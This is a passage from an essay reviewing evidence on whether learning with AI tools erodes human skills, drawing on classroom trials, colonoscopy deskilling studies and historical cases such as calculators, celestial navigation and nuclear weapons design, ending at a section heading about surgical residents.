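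Psychologists have found that recalling something strengthens memory of it more than seeing it again. People also tend to remember an answer better if they produced it themselves. Errors help if feedback follows, because the learner finds out which belief was wrong. For instance, a student who wrongly reads the slope as 2 learns that the equation must first be in the form y = mx + c. The hint-giving tutor preserved much of this process. Its instructions for this problem told it to begin by asking what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines, so the student still had to remember the rule.

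The programming trial fits this account. The median person without AI ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Some errors were specific to Trio, such as a warning that the programmer had started an operation without telling the program to wait for it. The quiz covered the same ideas. The people who asked the assistant to fix their errors got the lowest scores, so meeting an error seems to teach little unless the learner works out the cause. Shen and Tamkin suggest that working through errors probably explains the control group's advantage, but they did not vary the number of errors, so this remains a hypothesis.

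The fraction experiment helps separate the effect of attempting a problem from the effect of seeing its solution. Both groups saw the correct solution as feedback after every wrong answer, but they differed in how much of the work they had done before seeing it.

The form of an AI's explanation also affects how much people learn. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2025) in which people recommended exercises with help from an AI. They did better on their own afterwards if the AI had given contrastive explanations, which compared its choice with an alternative, than if it had explained only its choice. Contrast may help because learners can check their own thinking against it.

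Practice also feels less productive when it is harder. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) uses the psychologists Soderstrom and Bjork's distinction between performance (how well people do while they practise) and learning (what they can still do later). Help that improves performance can reduce learning, which would explain why the Turkish students misjudged their progress.

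### Help for beginners and for advanced learners

Complete beginners have no method to recall, so solving problems from scratch can use up their attention in guesswork. A full worked solution with an explanation often teaches them more. Once they understand the method, the same solution is redundant, and following it takes time away from practice and can interfere with what they already know. Educational psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. It also works in the other direction, since the brief hints and open problems that challenge advanced learners can leave beginners lost.

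This may explain part of the disagreement among the trials. The Turkish students had already studied each topic and had just watched a teacher review it, so they were ready to practise when the chatbot offered them finished answers. The young Python learners and Franco's undergraduates were new to their subjects, and AI did them no harm. However, these experiments differ in many other ways, and direct tests of this explanation are weak. Bastani and colleagues found that the chatbot lowered exam scores by 2.6 points more for students with above-average grades than for the others, but the standard error was 2.4. In the programming trial, the AI group scored lower at every level of experience, though very few participants were new to coding. The advantage of *AI Cosmos* was similar for people with more and less prior knowledge, but the subgroups had only 15 to 22 people per arm. *Exploring the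 effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between tasks that involve learning facts and those that involve solving problems.

The most suggestive observation comes from an AI tutor designed for a Harvard physics course. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reported that students seemed to learn more with it than in a class with an instructor. Barshay wrote for the Hechinger Report that when Greg Kestin, one of the tutor's creators, tried a version as a homework assistant, he saw promising signs on basic problems but not on advanced ones. This was his impression, not a measurement, and the same pattern would appear if the AI were worse at advanced physics.

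If the effect applies to AI, learners should get less help as they improve. A general chatbot gives a full answer to anyone who asks, so learners have to judge for themselves when to stop asking. The Turkish students judged their own learning badly, so teachers or software would probably have to decide for them.

### From a quiz to a supervisor

Almost all of these results come from tests given minutes or hours after practice, on the material people had just practised. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on AI tutors and found little evidence about delayed retention or about transfer, which is using a skill on a different kind of problem. Immediate tests may understate the harm, because memory research finds that people who reread material often do well for a few minutes but then forget it faster than people who practised recalling it. The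 only one-week result here, from the young Python learners, shows no sign that the harm grows with time.

A small loss in one session may also be temporary. Teachers return to important topics, and a programmer who uses Trio at work will keep encountering its errors. But later topics build on earlier ones, so small gaps could add up over several years of schooling. There is no trial evidence for either possibility. Grades can't settle the question either. Students score much higher on assignments they do with AI available than on supervised exams, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that the two also differ in format, stakes and timing.

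The two main experiments used chatbots that people had to question. Programmers now also use AI agents, and Shen and Tamkin expect these to reduce learning further because they require less participation. This seems likely, but their trial did not test it.

Overseeing AI requires judging someone else's answer, but the trials mostly asked people to produce their own. The programming quiz comes closest because it included finding bugs, but nobody had to find a fault in work that AI had done. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes one experiment in which people checked claims with AI help over several weeks. The judgments they made before getting the AI's help did not improve, and their accuracy on new claims immediately after using it declined. The same review describes work by Karny and colleagues (2024) that detected neither a loss of skill nor a lasting gain. It argues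 that none of these experiments can replace a delayed test of people's ability to verify. No one has yet followed learners from lessons with AI to a job in which they supervise it.

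## Can doctors trained with AI diagnose without it?

Colonoscopy studies come closest to the follow-up that the classroom trials lack. Some doctors learned the procedure with an AI system analyzing the video, and researchers later counted what they found with the system off. Three Polish doctors trained with AI did better on their own than three trained without it. A Norwegian trial of 13 doctors found no lasting change in either direction. At four Polish centers, experienced doctors working without AI found fewer growths than they had before the centers introduced it. Researchers did not randomly assign doctors to learn with or without AI in any of these studies.

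### The adenoma detection rate

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while drawing the camera back out. The doctor looks for growths called polyps, and above all for adenomas, the kind that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer after the examination. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) cites observational evidence that each extra percentage point is associated with about 3% less risk. For screening examinations, the American benchmark is 35% and the European benchmark is 25%.

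Doctors miss about a quarter of adenomas, according to studies in which a second examination immediately followed the first. AI detection systems analyze the video as the doctor works and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor still has to steer the camera, bring every fold of the bowel into view and decide whether a boxed spot is a polyp.

### Experienced doctors in Poland

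*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) started the current debate. Four Polish centers introduced an AI detection system in late 2021 as part of a trial, and afterwards doctors did some colonoscopies with it and some without. The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, doctors who perform this kind of examination, had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience.

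The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for other factors, including patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviewed the study and worried most about differences between the two groups of patients. Women made up 62% of the earlier group and 55% of the later one. Doctors in the study found adenomas more often in men, so on the study's own figures this change should have raised the later rate by a little less than one percentage point. The change in sex ratio therefore cannot explain the fall, but unmeasured differences still could. Zhou notes that it is unclear whether chance alone decided which of the later patients went without AI. If staff tended to use AI on patients who seemed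 likely to have polyps, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers also did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, and doctors who look for longer tend to find more.

Doctors may also have been busier. Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. Tucker, a computer scientist quoted on the same page, said the endoscopy department went through major changes midway through the study.

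Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and the examination counts support his doubt. If 648 of the 1,382 later examinations were unaided, the other 734 used AI, or about 39 per doctor. In the same three months the doctors averaged about 34 examinations each without AI, compared with 42 in the three months before. They were still practising without AI, so the study does not look like a case of skill fading through disuse.

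A change in attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the AI was on, perhaps because they were waiting for a box to appear. According to Scientific American, Budzyń's team thinks that continuous exposure to AI can leave doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. If so, the doctors still had the skill but weren't fully using it, and a reminder or a few weeks without AI might restore their performance.

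van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal that shares the study's title, proposed a more benign explanation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors may put less effort into spotting them and more into exposing the whole lining and judging what they find. The letter argues that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. This could well happen, but Budzyń's team did not measure how thoroughly doctors exposed the lining, and the doctors did find fewer adenomas when the tool was absent.

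The number of advanced adenomas, which are larger or closer to becoming cancer, barely changed, from 0.062 per examination before to 0.063 after. But the study was too small to show that doctors had overlooked only small growths. They found about 49 advanced adenomas in the earlier group and 41 in the later one. If doctors had begun to miss advanced adenomas as often as the detection rate implies for adenomas in general, the count would have dropped by about 0.013 per examination, which is less than the confidence interval's margin of 0.03 in each direction. Doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after, which is too few to compare.

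In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two of his co-authors called the work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to determine whether the effect is real. The study is fairly good evidence that something changed at these centers but weak evidence about the cause, so I would misread them if I treated the fall as a measured loss of skill.

It also covers people who learned to find polyps long before AI, so it cannot show whether trainees who start with AI will learn to find them.

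### Six new doctors and 6,000 patients

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed the records of six doctors from a single Polish center. All six had taken a theory course, observed for a month and then done at least 500 colonoscopies under supervision. Three trained with an AI detection system and three without one. The researchers then examined each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies without AI.

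The doctors trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of these examinations, compared with 30.3% for the others. They found sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to overlook, in 12.5%, compared with 7.1%. They also took about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, although withdrawal times were missing for 38% of examinations. The two groups of patients were very similar in age, sex and reasons for the examination.

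Orzeszko and colleagues think trainees learned to look carefully from using the AI. Detection systems raise many false alarms, and a trainee who must check each one may develop a habit of inspecting the lining closely and keep it after the alarms stop. The extra minute fits this explanation.

The reported confidence interval for the difference in adenoma detection, 2.9 to 7.6 points, overstates the certainty of the result because the calculation treats the 6,000 patients as independent evidence about training, when only six people were trained. The patient data give a quite precise estimate of how often these six doctors find adenomas, but they cannot show whether the three in the AI group would have been better anyway.

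Doctors' detection rates vary widely without AI. Earlier studies cited by Orzeszko and colleagues found rates from 14% to 36% among trainees. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports rates from 22% to 46% on a similar measure for seven fairly inexperienced Norwegian doctors before they used AI. Adjusted for chance, these doctors' underlying rates had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If the Polish doctors varied as much, the average rates of two groups of three would differ by 5 points or more over a third of the time, even if their training made no difference.

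A simpler argument leads to the same conclusion. There are 20 ways to choose three doctors out of six, so even if every doctor in the AI group had outperformed every doctor in the other group, a random split would produce that result one time in 20. Adding more patients per doctor would not change that probability.

Factors other than chance could also have affected the result. The researchers did not assign doctors to the groups at random, and the six had different supervisors, which matters because trainees tend to find more adenomas if their supervisors do. The researchers also had no data on how well the six performed during training. The study is still useful because it tested new doctors with the AI off, and it gives some reason to doubt that learning with AI must leave doctors unable to work without it.

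### Longer follow-up in Japan and Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors at one Japanese center for three years after it introduced AI, using more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), reports that the doctors' unaided detection rates did not decline. Doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations improved, even when they worked without AI. Those below 25% neither improved nor got worse. The commentary suggests that AI helps proficient doctors refine their existing skills, while weaker ones also need feedback from a teacher.

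None of the Japanese doctors was a beginner, and the research team included developers of the AI system. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so the improvement could have come from three more years of practice.

A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the examinations without AI, with cancers found at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that the AI's boxes may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Randomized trials make that unlikely as a general effect. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 22 studies, with more than 19,000 patients, in which doctors found advanced growths in 12.7% of examinations with AI and 11.5% without. Because the letter's data came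 from routine practice, doctors may have chosen when to use the AI, and the matching may not have captured their reasons.

According to the letter, the adenoma detection rate probably predicts cancer because it reflects how carefully a doctor inspects the bowel. An AI that marks tiny adenomas can raise the rate without making the doctor more careful, so the rate is a better measure of a doctor's skill, including a trainee's, when the AI is off.

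Pedersen and colleagues ran the most direct test of what happens when AI is taken away. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors all performed colonoscopies first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Seven of them had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and six had done more. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that needs no laboratory results.

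| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% of 678 | 39.5% of 651 | 36.3% of 476 |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% of 1,075 | 26.7% of 1,088 | 27.2% of 1,045 |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were almost the same as before AI (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34). They had expected the gain to last. Without that adjustment, the doctors appear to have kept more than half of the gain, because three doctors with below-average rates did only 56 of the 476 examinations in the last phase, which gave the better doctors more weight.

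They concluded that there was neither upskilling nor deskilling, but their data are consistent with either. For the less experienced doctors, the interval runs from a rate about 5 points lower than before to about 7 points higher. For the experienced doctors, it runs from about 5 points lower to 2 points higher, which includes most of the drop in Poland. Patients seen by the less experienced group in the last phase were also older and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease, and both differences are associated with more polyps. The estimate of 1.03 does not adjust for these differences, which could have hidden a small decline. Doctors could also have become worse at finding adenomas under 5 mm without any effect on this measure.

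The amount of exposure to AI may explain some of the disagreement with Orzeszko's results. The less experienced Norwegian doctors did an average of 93 colonoscopies with AI, after they had learned the basics without it. Orzeszko's trainees did at least 500, from the start of their supervised training.

### Better with the AI on, or better afterwards?

People often cite randomized trials as evidence that AI is good for trainees. These trials test whether trainees find more while the AI is on, and it is fairly clear that they do. Altal and colleagues combined five trials with 3,158 patients, in which the doctors were trainees or had limited experience. They found adenomas in 46.2% of examinations with AI and 38.2% without (a relative increase of 17%, interval 7% to 29%). The increase was larger in the right side of the bowel, where doctors more often miss cancers. They detected no difference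 in advanced adenomas, and they estimate that a similar future trial could plausibly find no benefit.

None of the five trials tested doctors in a later period without AI. Altal and colleagues therefore describe the systems as proven to aid performance but untested as a way to teach. They call the effect on later independent skill "the single most important unanswered question" in this literature.

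These two outcomes can move in opposite directions, as they did for the Turkish students whose practice scores rose while their exam scores fell. In one colonoscopy study that Orzeszko and colleagues cite, trainees using AI had a detection rate of 38%, close to the experts' 40%. A hospital with only those figures could not tell whether its trainees had become as good as the experts or were relying on the AI.

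The trials' unaided examinations also cannot show whether doctors trained with AI can diagnose without it. Researchers randomized patients, or procedure rooms and days, so the same trainees worked both with and without AI. If using AI taught them to look more carefully, their unaided examinations would also have improved, and the trial would understate the benefit of AI. If it made them less attentive when working without it, the trial would overstate the benefit. Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility of such overstatement in trials with experienced doctors.

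Trainees could also learn the AI's errors. In a Hong Kong trial included in the analysis, trainees' rate of removing harmless growths was 52.1% with AI and 35.0% without it. Some may have been learning to treat any spot the AI boxed as a polyp. That would be mis-skilling if it persisted with the AI off, but the researchers did not test whether it did.

### Radiology, pathology and diagnosis with language models

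The best evidence on AI in radiology comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening or to screening in which AI supported the radiologists. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and did 44% less reading. The rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was no worse. This is strong evidence for using AI in screening, but the trial did not test what the radiologists could find alone afterwards, and it did not study trainees.

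Sánchez reviewed evidence on AI and diagnosis from four databases. Only one of the nine primary studies he mainly relied on, the Polish colonoscopy study, measured how well doctors performed without AI after having used it. He selected the studies by judgment, and the nine do not include those by Orzeszko, Okumura or Pedersen, so there may be other relevant work, including in radiology and pathology.

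Unaided skill should be easier to test in radiology and pathology than in colonoscopy. Hospitals keep scans and tissue slides, often with a diagnosis that later events have confirmed. Every trainee could read the same cases without AI, and examiners would know what each one had missed. In colonoscopy, each doctor sees different patients, and nobody knows what a doctor missed unless someone repeats the examination.

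Language models raise a different problem because they can do more of the task. A detection system draws a box around a spot for the trainee to examine, while a chatbot can supply a list of possible diagnoses, the reasons for each and a plan for tests. In the Turkish experiment's terms, the box is closer to a hint and the chatbot's reply is closer to a finished answer, though the comparison is imperfect because finding the spot is a large part of what a colonoscopist has to learn. Still, good results from colonoscopy would not show that medical students can safely learn diagnosis with a chatbot.

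In the one randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez discusses, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors would have scored higher if they had adopted its answers. In other experiments, though, doctors do follow wrong advice from AI. A student who learned to use the model better would probably score higher while using it, but might also do less of the reasoning. The trial did not test the doctors again without the model, so it did not measure what they learned from it.

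### The case that AI will raise doctors' skills

Conventional colonoscopy training does not teach people to find polyps very well. Trainees' detection rates vary widely, and Altal and colleagues cite research in which trainees improved little after their training ended. A trainee who overlooks a polyp usually gets no feedback, because the supervisor has often overlooked it too or is not watching. Bainbridge argued that people develop this kind of knowledge through use and feedback. An AI that marks the polyp a second later gives this feedback when the trainee can learn from it, in every examination and whoever the supervisor is.

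This seems to me the strongest reason to expect a benefit,

 and it does not depend on Orzeszko's six doctors. It also explains why detection systems could do better than chatbots in classrooms: the trainee has already looked at the lining when the box appears, and so has at least had the chance to spot the polyp first. The argument is weaker if the box appears so quickly that trainees stop searching, as the eye-tracking results suggest may happen.

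The Norwegian results are the main evidence against lasting gains. If doctors learned a lot from AI feedback, the seven less experienced doctors should have kept some of their improvement, but Pedersen and colleagues could not detect any. Those doctors had only about 93 examinations each to learn from, though, and the study could have missed a moderate gain.

### A trial that would answer the question

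Altal and colleagues outline a trial that has not yet been done. Researchers would randomly assign trainees' exposure to AI, then test all the trainees during a planned period without it. They would measure how well trainees detect flat lesions and adenomas, including adenomas in the right side of the bowel. They would also assess inspection technique and, if possible, track where trainees look.

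The trial would have to randomize trainees rather than patients, and would need many more than six. Suppose trainees' underlying rates vary as much as the Norwegian doctors' did, and a 5-point difference between the groups would matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the trial would need about 38 trainees in each group if each did 200 unaided examinations, and still about 33 if each did 1,000. Researchers would therefore have to recruit from many hospitals, and should balance the groups within each hospital so that one group did not get all the good supervisors.

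Researchers could help to distinguish a lapsed habit from a missing skill by measuring trainees' unaided performance as soon as the AI was switched off and again after another 100 or 200 examinations. If the AI group started behind and caught up within a few weeks, its trainees had probably just stopped searching actively. If the gap persisted, they had probably not learned the skill. Researchers could also have everyone watch the same recorded colonoscopies without AI, which would remove differences between patients but would not test how well trainees handle the camera.

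It would be ethical to train one group without AI, at least for now. The American Gastroenterological Association declined in 2025 to recommend for or against AI detection because certainty about its long-term effects on cancer was very low. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomized trial has yet shown that AI detection reduces cancer cases or deaths. If one did, hospitals would find it harder to withhold AI from trainees' patients, and researchers would have to rely more on recorded cases.

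The main difficulty is how long a study would take. In an American trial that Altal and colleagues include, first-year trainees had done a median of 84 colonoscopies and third-year trainees 468, so following people through training and into independent practice would take at least three years. A trial with archived scans or slides could finish much sooner. Medical schools could run a similar trial of language models by randomly assigning students to use one or not during a clinical placement, then giving everyone new cases to diagnose without it several months later.

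## When has a skill been given up safely, and when not?

Longer studies may well confirm that people who learn with AI do worse without it, but that wouldn't by itself mean anyone is worse off. People have handed skills to machines for centuries and have mostly benefited. Few drivers can ride a horse, for example, and they don't need to. If AI systems become as dependable as cars, a doctor who can't diagnose without one may be no worse a doctor than one who can.

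Whether this reasoning holds depends on the skill and the machine. Schoolchildren's arithmetic, navigation by the stars and the design of nuclear weapons are cases in which people relied on a machine and later had reason to ask what they had lost.

### Calculators in mathematics lessons

Calculators are the usual example of a skill given up safely. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, a 1980 review, covered 34 studies from elementary school to college. A typical study compared classes that used calculators in lessons with classes that did not, testing both before and after. The calculator classes computed better, especially if they could also use calculators in the test, but there was little sign that they understood the concepts better.

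An exam taken with a calculator does not show what a pupil can do without one. In 1986, Hembree and Dessart combined 79 studies of pupils below college level and concluded that using calculators in lessons did not harm pupils' calculating skills, even when the tests allowed only pencil and paper. Basic skills improved in every grade except grade 4. Ellington later reviewed 54 studies. According to Drijvers's summary of her results, pupils' operational and problem-solving skills improved when calculators were an integral part of their teaching and testing.

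These findings are reassuring about calculators, but they don't show that pupils can safely give up arithmetic, because most classes used calculators alongside ordinary teaching and kept practicing written methods. In grade 4, the calculator may have done the very thing pupils were meant to learn, since at nine or ten they are still learning to multiply and divide larger numbers on paper. A calculator also leaves the pupil to decide which numbers to combine and how, whereas the plain chatbot in the Turkish classrooms did that too.

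Many adults have more or less given up long division, with little sign of harm. A calculator nearly always gives the right answer for the numbers entered, and a broken one costs a few dollars to replace. The most common mistake is probably pressing a wrong key, which a person with a rough idea of the answer can catch. People can also agree on when the machine itself is wrong. In 1994, Intel admitted that a circuit flaw made its Pentium chip miscalculate. MacKenzie (1996) remarks in *Knowing Machines*, a collection of essays on the sociology of technology, that everyone could call this an error because they shared human arithmetic as a standard. People have no such standard for judging much of the work that AI now does.

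### Navigating by the stars

A celestial navigator works out a ship's position by using a sextant to measure the angle between the horizon and the sun, the moon or a star. The US Naval Academy in Annapolis taught midshipmen to do this for more than a century. By 1995, the satellite-based Global Positioning System (GPS) could fix a position to within feet, while a skilled celestial navigator might get within a mile and a half.

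Accounts differ on when the Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation. *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) reports that a review begun in 1996 found the required course outdated. After consulting ship commanders, the superintendent cut the course in 1998 and added lessons on computer navigation. The Navy's own announcement, *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), gives the date as 2006, the year the Navy also ended training in the fleet. Both dates could be right if the Academy cut the full course in 1998 and the remaining instruction in 2006, but neither account says this.

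The Navy resumed celestial navigation training for ships' navigators in 2011, and the Naval Academy began teaching it again in the summer of 2015. An officer at the Academy told the Los Angeles Times that the problem with relying on computers was that "there's no backup", and the newspaper attributed the change to the threat of cyberattacks. Arneson considered worn equipment, electrical faults and satellite malfunctions more likely causes of failure. A retired captain pointed out that the United States might have to shut GPS down itself in a national emergency, because enemies could use it too.

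No disaster prompted the change. According to Military Times (2015), the government said it had never shut GPS off. The case is therefore evidence that the Navy thought it had accepted too much risk, but not that losing the skill had done any harm.

A Naval Academy instructor told Military Times that the Navy had not taught celestial navigation for about ten years, so its new lieutenants had never learned it. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, however, and one of its instructors shared his materials with Annapolis. A private foundation set up to keep the skill alive once had more than 500 navigators but disbanded in 2002. Its founder said that the old navigators had all died.

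The Academy also restored much less than it had dropped. Third-year midshipmen get three hours on the principles of celestial navigation, within a broader navigation course, with homework and tests. Ocean Navigator, a magazine for sailors, objected that this omits the navigator's core workload. Nearly 600 midshipmen a year also see some celestial navigation on summer cruises. Only a test at sea would establish whether a graduate could find a ship's position with the GPS off.

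### Designing weapons without testing them

The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosive test since 1992. Its designers now assess the weapons with computer simulations, smaller experiments and their own judgment. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that this judgment rests on tacit knowledge, which people have not fully put into words or symbols and so cannot pass on through documents alone. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is the standard example. For a weapons designer, it includes a feel for which parts of a simulation to trust. If nobody designed or built weapons for perhaps two generations, the people with this knowledge would die without passing it on, and a country that wanted new weapons would have to partly reinvent them, even with all the old documents.

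MacKenzie and Spinardi drew their evidence from history and interviews. Physicists at first expected the work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, to be fairly simple. An early plan called for 38 scientists and assistants, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The Soviet Union had a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, yet it took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the original project. Britain took five years to copy the same bomb, even with the help of scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired laboratory staff. Designers told them that the simulations were approximations, and that a new colleague took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried to write a classified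 textbook of weapons design and failed.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged several weaknesses in this evidence. Some designers opposed a ban on testing, so they had a motive to stress what testing taught them, though the minority who favored a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. The Soviet and British teams also had to produce their own plutonium, so the difficulty of design accounts for only part of the years they took. A later team would know from the start that a bomb is possible and could learn some of the skills in the nuclear power industry. MacKenzie and Spinardi had no example of a country that had lost the skill and tried to recover it, so their argument remains a forecast.

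People can come to trust a tool more while getting no new evidence that it is right. This happened when the United States voluntarily stopped testing nuclear weapons for three years from 1958. Veterans recalled that designers came to depend more on their computer programs and to believe them more, especially as senior staff left. One said that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". After testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that designers had severely underestimated how much aging affected the weapons, through the decay of a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts the blast. This cast doubt on many weapons in the stockpile.

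After 1992, the government set up the Stockpile Stewardship program to maintain the weapons without explosive tests. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, the laboratories received, among other things, some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and permission to continue underground plutonium experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The computers and experiments also helped the laboratories recruit and train new scientists. Even so, senior managers said that the reliability of the weapons ultimately depends on expert judgment.

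Los Alamos set up a course in 1996 to teach that judgment, while people with testing experience could still take part. *Learning the business* (Laird, 2025) describes the course, called the Theoretical Institute for Thermonuclear and Nuclear Studies, or TITANS, which takes 10 to 15 employees up to 20 hours a week for three years. Students learn to estimate a simulation's result before they run it and to compare the output with a rough calculation because, according to one of the course's deans, people often assume that the simulation is right. In the final year, they write a thesis on a problem that a weapon has or might develop, and defend it before a panel that can fail them.

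Los Alamos National Laboratory says it taught almost all its weapons courses face to face until recently. It is now piloting online teaching, including for TITANS. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, what students learn in the course by working beside experienced designers will be the hardest part to move online.

It is not clear how well the training of younger nuclear weapons designers has worked. Gusterson (2005) describes scientists learning to maintain devices they cannot test, and design teams afraid of changes as small as a new epoxy in an aging weapon. Experiments give the younger designers feedback on parts of their work, but none of these designers has compared a prediction with a new nuclear explosion.

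### What makes a lost skill dangerous

Losing a skill does harm if people later need it and can't relearn it in time. The table compares the three cases on the points that affect this. The relearning times for arithmetic and navigation are rough guesses.

| | Written arithmetic | Celestial navigation | Weapons designers' judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How reliable is the tool? | Almost always right | Accurate to within feet | Designers call a prediction within 25% of the measured yield "pretty good" |
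| Can it fail or be denied? | Yes, but a new one is cheap | Yes, perhaps for a whole fleet at once | The computers can be replaced, but the tests that corrected them have ended |
| Do errors show? | Usually, to someone who can estimate | Only if the crew has another way to find its position | Some may not, without a test |
| How long does the skill take to rebuild? | Weeks or months | Months, with a textbook and a teacher | Five to ten years |
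| Who still has it? | Teachers and many adults | The Merchant Marine Academy kept teaching it | A few dozen people in the early 1990s |

Losing a skill that is slow to rebuild matters only if someone needs it. Stone Age methods of shaping flint died out in industrial societies, and modern archaeologists had to work them out again. Nobody suffered in the meantime, because people had metal tools.

A reliable tool can still be dangerous if its errors are hard to see. When a GPS receiver goes blank, the crew knows to use another method, but a receiver that displays the wrong position can run the ship aground. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that navigators also use the stars to verify the GPS and the gyrocompass. They need this check even while the equipment seems to be working, whereas they need a backup only when it fails. Pilots need manual flying mostly as a backup, but overseers of AI need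 their skill mostly as a check. Overseeing AI is therefore unlike driving a car, because a driver can see whether the car is going the right way without knowing how to ride a horse.

The Navy's experience also suggests that not everyone has to keep a skill. One academy that kept teaching was enough for another to start again, although how many people an organization should keep in practice is a separate calculation. But the Merchant Marine Academy had not kept its course going for the Navy's benefit. An employer that gives up a skill hoping someone else has kept it is relying on luck, unless it has found out who still has the skill and whether they can teach it.

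### Two uses of AI

Most programmers can probably forget the exact commands of a programming language safely. If an AI system misnames a command, the program usually stops with an error message. A programmer who had to work without AI could look the commands up in the manuals and would be slower for a few weeks. Many people also still know the commands.

This covers only a small part of programming. Shen and Tamkin's participants also had to understand how several operations run at the same time, and a program with a mistake of that kind can appear to work. A programmer can look up a forgotten command, but may not notice such a mistake without having learned the concept.

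Medical diagnosis does badly on almost every point in the table. A plausible wrong diagnosis looks much like a right one, and many patients recover whatever the doctor decides, so a mistake may never be discovered. Doctors need years to learn the skill, and they learn it from doctors who already have it. If a hospital discovered after 15 years that its trainees had never learned to diagnose without AI, many of the people who could have taught them would have retired.

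Better AI would weaken this argument. GPT-4 already scored higher than the doctors on the written cases in the trial that Sánchez discusses. Hospitals can also compare an AI system's diagnoses with biopsies and with what later happened to the patients, and neither depends on a doctor's skill at diagnosis. These comparisons work well for common diseases, where there are enough cases to reveal a pattern of errors. For a rare or new disease there may be too few, and the hospital would need someone who could reason from the symptoms. Doctors learn to do that on common cases, so a hospital that leaves routine diagnoses to AI also deprives its trainees of the practice that prepares them for rare ones.

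## Is AI removing the junior work that produces experts?

Law firms, accountants and software companies train beginners on routine work, as hospitals do, and AI systems can now do a good deal of it. American payroll records show that employment of people in their early twenties has lagged in the jobs where AI can do the most. Economists disagree about how much of this AI caused. There is less evidence on whether the juniors employers still hire do the work that used to train beginners.

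### What junior work teaches

A law firm pays a junior lawyer to read contracts because someone has to read them, but she also learns from the work. After a few hundred contracts she knows what an ordinary clause looks like, so she notices an odd one. A senior colleague marks up her drafts, which shows her where her judgment was wrong. She also sits in on calls and hears which points he lets go, though he might find it hard to write down how he chooses them.

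When a junior employee does the reading for a client, the client pays only for the reading, but the work also trains her. If an AI system does it instead, that training stops, even though nobody at the firm decided to stop it. Some junior work teaches very little. Someone who formats slides every night has probably learned all they can from it within a month, and AI could give them more time for better work. Whether it does depends on what work employers give juniors instead.

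### Residents and the surgical robot

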